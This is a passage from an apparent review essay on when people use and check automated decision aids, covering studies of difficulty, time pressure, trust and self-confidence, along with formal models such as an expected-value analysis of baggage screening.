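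Darr came closer to testing whether the effects of traits depend on the task. In her thesis experiment, 68 students each did two vigilance tasks, one monitoring and one inspection. Her results suggested that how well personality and cognitive measures predict performance may depend on the task. Because the same people did both tasks, differences between samples cannot explain the pattern. But the tasks differed in several ways, including complexity and the type of judgement, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Performing a vigilance task also differs from checking an automated aid.

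### The two effects of difficulty

A hard task gives people more reason to want help, but it can also make the aid perform worse. The invented figures below show how these effects can conflict.

| | Person alone is right | Aid is right | Gain from following the aid | Aid's errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 95% | +5 points | 5 |
| Hard cases, capable aid | 60% | 80% | +20 points | 20 |
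| Hard cases, poor aid | 60% | 55% | −5 points | 45 |

People gain four times as much from the capable aid's advice on hard cases as on easy ones, but they also see up to four times as many of its errors. People who compare the aid with their own ability will follow it more on hard cases, while those who only count its errors will follow it less. Researchers therefore need to report how difficulty affects both the person and the aid.

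*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested which effect is stronger. Participants steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with an aid that advised them to turn left or right. The aid was correct on about 87 percent of the problems that required a turn. In the second of two experiments, the researchers sorted the problems into three levels of difficulty by how close the two ships would come.

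People followed the aid's advice less when problems were harder, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. The researchers attributed this to the aid's lower accuracy on hard problems, which reduced trust. Another possibility is that people relied on a simple rule the researchers had taught them, that a ship should normally turn right to pass behind the other. In an earlier study with a similar task, people followed 89 percent of recommendations to turn right but only 63 percent of those to turn left. When neither turn looks clearly better, the rule may seem safer than advice that contradicts it.

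In Drzakowski's study, by contrast, students switched the detector on more often for harder images. The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. A person may ask for advice on a hard case because she is unsure, then reject the advice because she doubts the aid can handle the case either.

Feedback may also change which effect is stronger. Participants in the ship experiments received a score after each problem, so they had some evidence of whether the advice had been good. Without feedback, people notice an aid's errors only if they can solve the case themselves, which they can do more often on easy cases. Suppose an aid makes 5 errors per 100 easy cases and people notice 90 percent of them, while it makes 20 errors per 100 hard cases and people notice 20 percent. They will notice 4.5 errors per 100 easy cases and 4 per 100 hard ones. They may then trust the aid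 about equally on both, although it is four times as likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied task difficulty and the aid's accuracy separately in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Thirty-six students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They did this without an aid, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, and with one that was right half the time. On easy shapes, students took about 15 milliseconds longer to answer correctly with the more accurate aid than without an aid. On difficult shapes, the difference was only 1 millisecond. The aid's advice may have slightly distracted students when they could already see the answer.

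These differences are tiny, and the confidence interval for each includes zero, although the interaction between difficulty and type of aid was statistically significant (p = .03). In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different accuracy at random. Whether each piece of advice was correct then mattered more, and the reliability of the aid giving it mattered less. Difficulty and accuracy may therefore combine differently when people cannot easily learn which aid is which. Neither experiment measured whether students would choose to use an aid, because the advice appeared automatically.

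### Time pressure

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on an aid, and earlier experiments have found both more and less reliance. Advice can save time, but people in a hurry may ignore it because reading it takes time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate displayed. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

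For each image, the researchers calculated

reliance = |aided estimate − unaided estimate| / (|aided estimate − unaided estimate| + |aided estimate − AI's estimate|).

If a pathologist estimates 40 percent alone and 50 percent after the AI suggests 60 percent, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or .50. A score of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's.

Average reliance rose from .48 without a time limit to .54 with one (t(27) = 2.55, p = .017). This is a moderate effect, about half the standard deviation of each person's change in reliance between the two conditions. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from these figures, runs from about .01 to .11, so the true effect could be very small.

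Part of the increase might also come from hurried people giving less consistent estimates. If the pathologist in the example had moved from 40 to 30 percent, away from the AI's estimate, the formula would still give a reliance of .25. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of what the formula counts as reliance would appear even without an AI. Asking a control group to make both sets of estimates alone, with and without a time limit, would show how much.

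The pathologists changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25 percent threshold used in genetic testing. The rate was the same with and without the time limit, with 19 cases in each condition. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe, but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

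Reliance fell by .06 with each step up in experience, which was measured in four levels from less than 5 years to more than 15. The predicted difference between the least and most experienced people was therefore .18, three times the effect of the time limit. Reliance fell by .03 for each additional point of confidence in the unaided estimate (p = .050), but rose by .08 for each additional point of confidence in the aided estimate.

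These two results for confidence may be compatible. People who are sure of their own answer have less reason to change it. People rated their confidence in the aided estimate after seeing the AI's advice, so that confidence could result from relying on that advice. Someone who has moved close to the AI's answer may feel more confident because the two answers now agree.

Rosbach and colleagues treated people's confidence in their unaided estimates as a measure of self-efficacy, but people rated it separately for each image. The ratings therefore reflect how difficult the image was as well as how capable the person felt. Each person's average rating would be a better measure of self-efficacy, and each rating's deviation from that average would be closer to a measure of the image's difficulty.

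The experiment included person factors and time pressure, but the researchers analysed them separately, so the results do not show whether experience keeps people from relying more on AI when they are hurried. Adding the product of experience and time pressure to the equation would test this. The estimate would be imprecise, though, because the study had 28 participants and only two of them had less than five years' experience.

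A ten-second countdown is a task factor under the rule for separating task from situation, because it is part of the assignment. Rosbach and colleagues noted that real pressure in pathology usually comes from having many cases. A pathologist with a long queue can spend more time on a difficult case and less on an easy one, but a fixed countdown doesn't allow this.

### Army pilots under high demand

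In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did four simulated flight tasks at once. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and they received a prompt to do so when their performance fell too low. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

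Whether aviators handed over a task without a prompt depended strongly on the task. Each task could be handed over this way 68 times, once per aviator per trial.

| Task | Share of trials in which aviators handed it over unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 87% |
| Tracking | 75% |
| Communications | 37% |
| System monitoring | 35% |

Ranes and colleagues suggested that aviators preferred to hand over tasks that needed continuous attention. The four tasks in the experiment also differed in other ways, so continuous attention may not be the reason for the preference.

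Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher, while the type of task made no clear difference. The prompts appeared only when performance was already poor, so the workload result may not apply to people who are busy but coping.

People who generally trusted technology more also reported more trust in this automation, but neither kind of trust predicted use. With 17 people, a simple correlation had to exceed .48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a correlation as large as the .30 that Drzakowski found between trust and use. The automation's reliability did not affect use either. This agrees with the research on optional aids that Patton summarised, but five minutes may have been too short for people to notice the difference in reliability.

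The Army study shows that task factors can affect use strongly enough to be detected in a very small sample. Every aviator did all the tasks, so the design was far better at detecting differences between tasks than differences between aviators. The study therefore does not show that person factors are unimportant.

We can learn little about distraction from these experiments, because the extra tasks were always part of the assignment and people were supposed to divide their attention. A ringing phone or a talkative colleague also takes attention away from an aid, but people can try to ignore it, and some are better at this than others. Attentional control might therefore matter more under distraction than under the same amount of assigned work.

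### Accountability and incentives

Holding people accountable for their decisions doesn't necessarily change how they treat an automated aid. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance. A reanalysis of the data showed that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more.

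Accountability imposed by an experimenter is a situation factor, but feeling accountable also depends on the person. The pilots who checked more may already have been more conscientious. They may also have reported feeling accountable because they remembered checking carefully. The experimenter's demands may have added little because professional pilots already expect to answer for what happens on a flight.

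What people are accountable for also matters. Many researchers who study judgement prefer to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision, because they worry that judging people only on results makes them anxious and less thoughtful. A screener who has to explain how she verified an alarm has a direct reason to check it. If she is accountable only for missed weapons, she might skip the image and search every bag that sets off the alarm.

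Offering people more money may also make them rely less on an aid. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an aid more when the researchers labelled a visual search task as difficult, whatever its true difficulty. But when tasks labelled as difficult carried higher rewards, people tended to rely more on themselves. A bonus for good performance may therefore make people try harder without making them use an aid more.

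### Situational strength

Personality psychologists have a general theory that traits predict behaviour better in weak situations than in strong ones. Walter Mischel drew this distinction in the 1970s. A strong situation gives nearly everyone the same idea of what to do and good reason to do it, while a weak one leaves people to decide for themselves. For example, most drivers stop at a red light whatever their personality, but they differ more in what they do at a yellow one.

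Later researchers divided situational strength into four parts: how clear the demands are, how consistent they are with each other, how much they constrain people's choices, and how serious the consequences are. An employer can make the demand to check an automated aid clearer by writing it into the rules, and more consequential by rewarding staff who check. But if the employer also demands that staff process more cases per hour, the demands conflict and the situation becomes weaker.

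Some of the best evidence comes from comparing jobs. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations that constrained people less. In 2015, Timothy Judge and Cindy Zapata found that all five major personality traits predicted performance better in jobs where people had more freedom in how they worked.

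William Cooper and Michael Withey reviewed the theory in 2009 and found little direct evidence for it, although psychologists often treated it as established. Comparisons between jobs provide only indirect evidence, because jobs with more freedom also tend to differ in complexity, pay and the people who choose them. Experiments that vary the strength of the situation while keeping the task the same would be more convincing. Another objection is that a demanding situation can bring out a trait instead of suppressing it. Judge and Zapata also found that some traits predicted performance better in jobs that called for them, such as extraversion in jobs that need social skills. Similarly, a competition for a prize might make ambitious people work harder while others ignore it.

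If the $50 prize made nearly all of Drzakowski's students careful, situational strength could explain why conscientiousness predicted neither decision in 2005. But the prize was a weak incentive. It was worth about $1.56 per student on average, and students who thought they were doing badly had little reason to keep trying. The scoring rules were clear about results but did not specify when to use the detector or how often to check it.

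The students' behaviour doesn't fit a strong situation either. Among those who could choose, use of the detector still varied with trust and liking. An incentive strong enough to make everyone use the detector in the same way would have weakened these relations too. The prize may have equalised effort without equalising opinions about the detector, but Drzakowski did not vary the prize, so her results cannot confirm this.

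In her second version, the detector was always on. This was the strongest possible situation for use but a much weaker one for monitoring, because students could still decide whether to check.

The theory also needs a more exact prediction than "a lower correlation". Suppose that differences in conscientiousness produce a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in how often people check an aid, and that everything else produces one of 9 points. The correlation is then

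3 / √(3² + 9²) = .32.

If a strong incentive halves both the influence of conscientiousness and the spread of behaviour, the correlation stays at .32. If it halves only the influence of conscientiousness, the correlation falls to .16. In both cases, one standard deviation more conscientiousness goes with 1.5 more percentage points of checking instead of 3. A test of situational strength should therefore report this slope and the spread of behaviour as well as the correlation.

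### Predictions to make in advance

Each of these explanations predicts how the effect of a trait changes with the task or situation. The next table applies them to the effect of conscientiousness on the share of an aid's verdicts that people check. A researcher who writes down such predictions before collecting data cannot later choose whichever moderator fits the results.

| Change | Explanation | Predicted effect of conscientiousness on checking | Result that would count against it |
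|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 60 minutes | Less conscientious people lose motivation sooner | Grows from near zero | Checking falls equally fast in everyone |
| From one task to several | Conscientious people concentrate on their main job | Shrinks and may become negative | The effect stays the same or grows |
| From a small prize to a bonus for each error caught | Everyone has a good reason to check | Shrinks in percentage points | The slope stays the same or grows |
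| From no time limit to ten seconds per case | Nobody has much time to check | Shrinks in percentage points | Conscientious people keep checking while others stop |

To make the prediction for session length more exact, suppose that everyone starts by checking equally often and then checks less over time. Suppose also that the decline is 2 percentage points smaller per ten minutes for each standard deviation of conscientiousness. After t minutes, the trait's effect is 0.2 × t points. Because the effect grows steadily from zero, its average over a session of L minutes is half its final size, or 0.1 × L points, which is 2 points for a 20-minute session and 6 for an hour. If people's average checking rates have a standard deviation of 20 points in both sessions, conscientiousness correlates .10 with average checking in the shorter session and .30 in the longer one.

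Drzakowski's 20-minute results allow a correlation of .10, so they are compatible with a substantial effect of conscientiousness in longer sessions.

Comparing the first and last 20 minutes of a one-hour session would be a better test than comparing a short session with a long one, partly because it uses the same people. Under the same assumptions, the average effect is 2 points in the first 20 minutes and 10 in the last 20, a difference of 8 points instead of 4. But the effect cannot grow forever, because if everyone eventually stops checking, there will be no differences between people for the trait to predict.

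A heavier task load should strengthen the effect of ability on monitoring, but not the effect of conscientiousness. When monitoring is the only task, nearly everyone may catch the aid's failures, so the ability to divide attention should make little difference. It should matter more with several tasks, because some people will manage to watch the aid while others won't. If a study found that several tasks strengthened the effects of both attentional control and conscientiousness, that would support the prediction about ability but count against the one about conscientiousness.

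The prediction about length may hold only for aids with steady accuracy. In the 1993 study, people using a program whose accuracy changed kept checking well enough to catch most of its failures, so less conscientious people may not fall behind with such an aid. For a long session with several tasks, the table does not predict whether the effect of conscientiousness will grow or shrink, since length should strengthen it and load should weaken it. Predicting this would require estimates of the size of both changes.

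## Turning four lists into a model that predicts

To predict the result when two factors have opposing effects, a researcher needs a model that specifies how large each effect is and how the factors change one another. Most published frameworks for use and monitoring do not provide this, but a few models calculate what a person will choose.

### What the frameworks say about combination

In the 1990s, Victor Riley drew a diagram of reliance with arrows connecting factors such as workload, skill, risk, trust, self-confidence and the machine's accuracy. Later frameworks gave the relationships between factors more structure. Dzindolet and colleagues traced use to cognitive, social and motivational processes, and Lee and See arranged the influences in a chain from beliefs to behaviour. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) made attention central to their model of complacency. McBride, Rogers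 and Fisk reviewed the variables that affect how people detect, understand and correct an aid's errors, and Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) reviewed those that affect trust.

| Framework | How the factors combine | Interaction with a stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | Arrows run from one factor to another | None, since an arrow shows only that a link exists |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | People compare the aid's reliability with their own, and weigh effort against rewards | A more reliable aid raises use only once people think it is better than they are |
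| Lee and See | Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions shape behaviour | Trust matters less in stable, well-structured work |
| Parasuraman and Manzey | Personal, situational and machine characteristics together draw attention away from the aid | Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention |
| McBride and colleagues | Automation, person and task variables, plus "emergent" ones | None follows from the categories themselves |
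| Hoff and Bashir | Trust has dispositional, situational and learned layers | Trust guides behaviour more when people are freer to decide |

Most of the frameworks give the direction of at least one interaction, but none gives a size. The emergent category is still useful because it covers variables such as trust and workload, which arise only when a particular person works with a particular aid on a particular task.

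A framework that doesn't specify how large each effect is can support opposite predictions. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that larger rewards make people work harder and rely on an aid less, which can lead to disuse. But in discussing experiments where students neglected a better aid, they predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse. Either prediction could be right, because a reward gives people a reason to try harder and a reason to pick the more accurate source, and the framework has no weights for comparing the two.

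Their claim about reliability is more precise because it sets a threshold, which they use to explain why the monitoring program's accuracy made no difference in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. However, the threshold can explain almost any result unless researchers ask people to estimate both the aid's accuracy and their own.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The simplest model that calculates a choice comes from Lee and Moray's 1994 work with a simulated pasteurising plant. Operators ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Their use of automation followed a subtraction:

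preference for automation = trust in the automation − self-confidence in manual control.

The relation between this difference and use is an S-shaped curve, because operators seldom used automation for only part of a trial. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, fitted such a curve to simulated operators. If x is trust minus self-confidence, then

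percentage use = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09))).

Use is 11 percent when x is −0.5, 61 percent when x is 0, 95 percent when x is 0.5 and almost 100 percent when x is 1. Half a unit more trust therefore adds 50 percentage points of use for someone whose self-confidence was half a unit above her trust, but only about 4 for someone whose trust was half a unit above her self-confidence. The effect of trust depends on self-confidence even though the model only subtracts one from the other.

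At the bottom of the curve, where use is rare, trust should affect use more among people with low self-confidence. Use was rare in Drzakowski's experiment, and she predicted an interaction in this direction, but she did not find a significant one.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported that a model of this kind, based on trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so trust was related to both use and monitoring.

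Those percentages overstate how well trust and self-confidence alone would predict a new operator's choices. The model also used each operator's earlier use of the automation, and Dzindolet and colleagues note that operators rarely changed an allocation within a session, even after a failure. Predicting that each operator would repeat their last choice would therefore have been quite accurate. The model's fixed bias also came from the operator's own record. But Lee found that these biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so a questionnaire might give a rough estimate of the bias in advance.

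The gap between trust and self-confidence may also explain why task difficulty has had inconsistent effects on the use of optional aids. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* reports three experiments. In the first, a harder version of a warehouse task changed neither people's self-confidence nor how much they used automation. In the second, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding people felt the work was and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. A task factor may therefore affect use only if people notice it.

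### Adding memory to the subtraction

Trust usually declines over several trials after a fault and takes time to recover. Gao and Lee modelled this by extending decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and preference for one option builds up until it crosses a threshold.

In Gao and Lee's illustration, a person who relies on automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if a fault affects manual control. A person who uses manual control gains 200 points in the first case and loses 200 in the second. If the points are taken at face value, someone who gives 60 percent of her attention to the first case values automation at −100 and manual control at +40. Her preference then drifts towards manual control, varying randomly as her attention shifts.

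The original theory describes a single decision. An operator makes many, and each one affects what she sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added a belief about the automation's capability, which changes with experience:

belief now = previous belief + (1/b) × (actual capability − previous belief)

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief now + random noise

preference now = trust now − self-confidence now.

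Self-confidence follows the same equations, with the operator's own capability as the input. A larger b means the display conveys capability less clearly, and a larger s means trust follows belief more quickly. The operator switches to manual control when her preference falls below −θ and back to automation when it rises above θ. Between those limits, she stays with whichever she is using.

Suppose the automation's capability drops from 1 to 0.2 while the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7. This example uses Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 and leaves out the noise. With a fairly clear display (b = 2), trust falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35 over the next four steps. It is below her self-confidence by the second step, but she does not switch to manual control until the fourth. With a poor display (b = 10), she does not switch until the thirteenth.

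If the automation then recovers completely, her belief rises as fast as it fell, provided she can see how it performs while she works by hand. If its performance is visible only when it is on, her belief drifts back towards its starting value, closing 2 percent of the gap at each step under Gao and Lee's setting. In their simulations, operators returned to the automation sooner when its performance stayed visible. They suggested this might explain why earlier studies disagreed about how quickly trust and reliance recover.

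Two operators with the same traits, facing the same machine and task, can behave differently because one of them switched the machine off earlier, so a forecast based only on present conditions would not predict the difference.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people over 28 trials of another pasteurising experiment. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the distribution of use. But they chose some of its settings to fit the same data, so this did not test the model on new people.

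They also reported how the fit in one condition changed when they varied one setting at a time. With the chosen values, the model explained 79 percent of the variance. It explained 77 percent when trust followed belief immediately, and 80 percent when the display was assumed to be perfectly clear. Removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6 percent, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, unlike the real ones. These data support the threshold much more strongly than they support any particular speed of change in trust.

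Every simulated operator in a condition had the same settings and differed only through random noise. The model can therefore reproduce how many people use the automation but not predict which people will. The settings could represent person factors. For example, general trust in machines might raise the starting belief, and reluctance to change plans might raise the threshold. Gao and Lee did not link any setting to a measured trait.

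### How quickly beliefs change

A standard for how much one success or failure should change a belief comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used this version:

new belief = old belief + (outcome − old belief) / (k + t).

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far. The strength of the initial belief, k, is expressed as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Someone whose initial belief is 70 percent, with k = 9, should fall to 63 percent after one error.

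The researchers gave 240 people ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. For each one, people either answered it themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. The AI was right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the travel problems and 90 percent of the picture questions.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the formula required (0.52). The person in the example would fall to about 66 percent instead of 63. But the true rate may be closer to the formula's, because Biswas and colleagues estimated k from people's answers about how they would react to imagined successes and failures. Errors in those answers would pull the estimate towards zero even if people updated perfectly.

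Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When people's ratings were 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting beliefs in the next were about 3 points higher. The order in which people see an AI's strengths and weaknesses can therefore affect how much they use it.

This experiment also tests Lee and Moray's subtraction, which gives trust and self-confidence equal and opposite weights. With both on the same scale, the weights were 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. Each has a standard error of about 0.33, so they could well be equal in size. Biswas and colleagues describe belief as the dominant influence, but the difference is too small to establish that. For someone with a 50 percent chance of letting the AI answer, 10 points more belief would raise that chance to about 55 percent, and 10 points more self-confidence would lower it to about 46 percent.

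People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation had initial beliefs 8.4 points higher on average. If the trait affects use only through belief, a rough calculation suggests that this difference would raise a 50 percent chance of delegating to about 54 percent, an effect that a small study could easily miss.

Belief had the weakest effect on delegation in the picture task. People already delegated most of those questions, which may explain part of this but probably not all of it, because the regression already allows for effects to shrink as delegation nears 100 percent. The AI was always most accurate on pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the task's influence from the machine's.

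### An expected-value model of baggage screening

In 2000, Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Gao and Lee point out that this kind of analysis identifies the best choice but doesn't describe how people actually choose. It is still a useful starting point for prediction because it shows how the four kinds of influence could combine.

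Take the scoring from the 2005 experiment, with weapons in 30 percent of bags. Assume that the detector is equally accurate on bags with and without weapons, never breaks down and adds five seconds to each bag. If p is the share of bags it classifies correctly, someone who always follows it earns on average

0.3 × [100p − 100(1 − p)] + 0.7 × [25p − 25(1 − p)] = 47.5 × (2p − 1) points per bag.

Per bag, both the 85 percent detector (33.25 points) and the 65 percent one (14.25) therefore beat searching everything (12.5), but time is limited.

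If a bag takes t seconds without the detector and there is an endless supply of bags, the better detector is worth using when 33.25 / (t + 5) is greater than 12.5 / t, or when t is more than about 3 seconds. The poorer one is worth using only when t is more than about 36 seconds.

A screener can also rely on her own judgement. Suppose that, working alone, she judges 70 percent of bags correctly and takes ten seconds per bag. The first row of the next table shows this starting case, and each later row changes one factor from it. The figures are points per minute, before the fixed deduction for time.

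| Change | Her own judgement | Following the detector | Searching every bag | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 133 | 75 | Detector |
| Machine: detector right on 65%, not 85% | 114 | 57 | 75 | Own judgement |
| Person: screener right on 80%, not 70% | 171 | 133 | 75 | Own judgement |
| Task: a miss costs 1,000 points, not 100 | −372 | −29 | 75 | Search every bag |
| Situation: a queue cuts the time to 5 seconds a bag | 228 | 200 | 150 | Own judgement |

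Each change reverses the decision to use the detector. At ten seconds a bag, anyone more than about 73 percent accurate does better without the detector, which is 85 percent accurate. The queue lowers that threshold to 67.5 percent, because a five-second scan then doubles the time per bag instead of increasing it by half. This assumes that she stays as accurate when she hurries. If her accuracy fell to 65 percent, she would earn 171 points a minute alone, and using the detector would again be better.

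The formula produces interactions although it contains no interaction term. The queue changes the best choice only for people between 67.5 and 73 percent accurate, and only if the detector is good. With the 65 percent detector, they should leave the detector off with or without a queue. If the penalty for a miss is 1,000 points, everyone in that range should search every bag, whatever the queue or the detector. This is a four-way interaction, as the strict reading of Drzakowski's claim requires, but it follows from a few measurable quantities, so a researcher would not have to estimate it separately from the many other possible interactions.

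A larger penalty for a miss reverses the choice because a screener has to be surer that a bag is safe before she clears it. Under the original scoring, she should search when the chance of a weapon is above 20 percent. After a "SAFE" verdict from the better detector, the chance is 7 percent, so she should clear the bag. If the penalty for a miss is 1,000 points, she should search when the chance is above about 4 percent, so she should search the bag even after a "SAFE" verdict.

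The effect of this penalty also depends on how common weapons are. If only 1 percent of bags contain one, about 5 percent of the better detector's alarms are correct. Under the original scoring, that is too few to justify a search, so the screener should clear every bag and leave the detector off. Raising the penalty for a miss to 1,000 points makes the alarms worth following, although the same change makes the detector useless when weapons are common. Parasuraman and Riley gave a related explanation for disuse, which is that designers often ignore how rare a problem is when they balance false alarms against misses.

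### Monitoring and selective use in the same model

The 20 percent rule can also show when checking a verdict is worthwhile. Suppose the better detector displays "SAFE", but a screener who is right 75 percent of the time thinks she sees a weapon. If her errors are independent of the detector's, the chance of a weapon rises from 7 to 18 percent, still below 20. The check isn't worthwhile because she should clear the bag whatever she sees.

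| Detector | Accuracy needed for a check of "SAFE" to matter | Accuracy needed for a check of "ALERT!" to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 85% of bags | 77% | 91% |
| Right on 65% of bags | 52% | 76% |

How a person's skill affects the value of monitoring therefore depends on the detector and its verdict. A screener who is 80 percent accurate should consider checking both kinds of verdict from the poorer detector, but only "SAFE" verdicts from the better one. These limits would be higher if they included the time that checking takes.

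The model can also explain why someone might use an aid on only some bags. Suppose half the bags are easy and half are hard, and a screener working alone takes ten seconds per bag and is right on 90 percent of the easy ones and 65 percent of the hard ones. In 20 minutes, she can screen 120 bags alone and earn 3,135 points. If she uses the better detector on every bag, she finishes 80 and earns 2,660. If she uses it only on the hard ones, she finishes 96 and earns 3,420. Drzakowski's students did use the detector more on harder images.

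### Perceived accuracy

People cannot act on accuracy they don't know about. To predict their choices, a researcher has to replace the actual accuracies in the formula with the ones people believe. Trust then becomes the perceived accuracy of the detector, and self-efficacy becomes the screener's perceived accuracy without it. For anyone who prefers her own judgement to searching every bag, the model predicts that she will use the detector when

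own perceived accuracy − 50 < [t / (t + 5)] × (detector's perceived accuracy − 50),

with both accuracies in percent.

If scans took no time, the fraction would be 1, and she would use the detector whenever she thought it more accurate than herself, as in Lee and Moray's subtraction. At ten seconds a bag, the fraction is two-thirds, and at five seconds it is one-half. A screener in a hurry should therefore give less weight to her trust in the detector, relative to her self-efficacy, than one with plenty of time. This interaction between person and situation has a predicted direction and size.

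The 2005 results do not fit the model well. The model predicts that students who had heard their detector was right 85 percent of the time would use it rarely if they believed the false practice score of 90 percent, and often if they believed the score of 45 percent. Yet self-efficacy was almost unrelated to use.

The students may not have fully believed their scores, and a self-efficacy rating on a five-point scale cannot go into the formula. Asking students how many bags in 100 they expected to get right, alone and with the detector, would have allowed a proper test.

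### Where people depart from the model

Some departures come from mistaken beliefs, which the formula can include. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how many errors a new aid would make on 200 slides. They expected about 14 from an automated aid and 46 from a human one, although the instructions said neither aid was perfect. The researchers also argue that people tend to overestimate their own ability. Overestimating the aid increases use and overestimating oneself reduces it, so the combined effect depends on which overestimate is larger. Feedback showing that the program had done better than the participants reduced disuse, as the model would predict.

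Other departures involve preferences that the points leave out. In another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 67 percent of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had. Some people felt obliged to rely on themselves. In one study, 17 percent of those with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 44 percent of those with a human aid. One student thought it was fairer for the reward to reflect their own performance. Better information about accuracy might not change such a person's choice.

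People may also keep using whatever they started with because switching takes effort. Lee and See note that an operator can trust an aid and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. A model can represent the effort of switching with a penalty for each switch or with Gao and Lee's threshold. It can represent a preference for doing the work oneself with a bonus for each unaided decision. For example, if a screener valued working alone at 5 points a bag, then at ten seconds a bag she would leave the better detector off once her own accuracy passed 68 percent instead of 73 percent.

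## Planning a study that can detect interactions

A study with one variable of each kind (machine, person, task and situation) has 11 possible interactions. With three variables of each kind, there are many more:

| Interaction | Combinations of kinds | Choices of one variable from each kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 54 |
| Three-way | 4 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 108 |
| Four-way | 1 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 81 |

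That makes 243 interactions, not counting those between variables of the same kind, such as two traits. If none were real, about 12 would still reach significance at the 5 percent level when predicting use, and about another 12 when predicting monitoring.

Read strictly, Drzakowski's claim concerns only the last row of the table. Lane writes in *Interaction (8 of 8)* that such interactions are usually very hard to interpret and rarely meaningful. The expected-value model of baggage screening does produce one that makes sense, but only because the formula explains where it comes from, and a researcher who starts with 81 coefficients has no such explanation.

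### Cronbach's argument and his later doubts

The general case for studying how people and conditions combine comes from Cronbach's *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957). He divided psychologists into experimenters, who change conditions and compare averages, and correlators, who measure how people differ under fixed conditions. Each group treated what the other studied as error, so neither could find out whether the best treatment depends on the person.

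Cronbach thought this mattered because most practical decisions are choices between treatments. A test that predicts success equally well under every treatment doesn't help anyone choose between them. At a checkpoint, for example, a test of general ability might predict how well people will perform with or without a detector. But it would help a manager decide who should have the detector only if the detector's benefit varied with the test score.

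His example was a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children saw a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was about the same in the two groups. But scores on a general mental test correlated .77 with how much children learned from the film, and only .30 with how much they learned from the text. A study would need about 35 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large.

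Eighteen years later, in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1975) no longer thought this programme was enough. If a treatment's effect depends on the person, that dependence may itself change with a third factor, and so on without end. He also warned that generalisations decay over time, and asked whether social scientists should aim for lasting laws at all.

The programme's results were also disappointing. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* (2022) describes Cronbach and Richard Snow's major book on the subject as full of null results. The interactions may have been absent, or the studies may have been too small to detect them.

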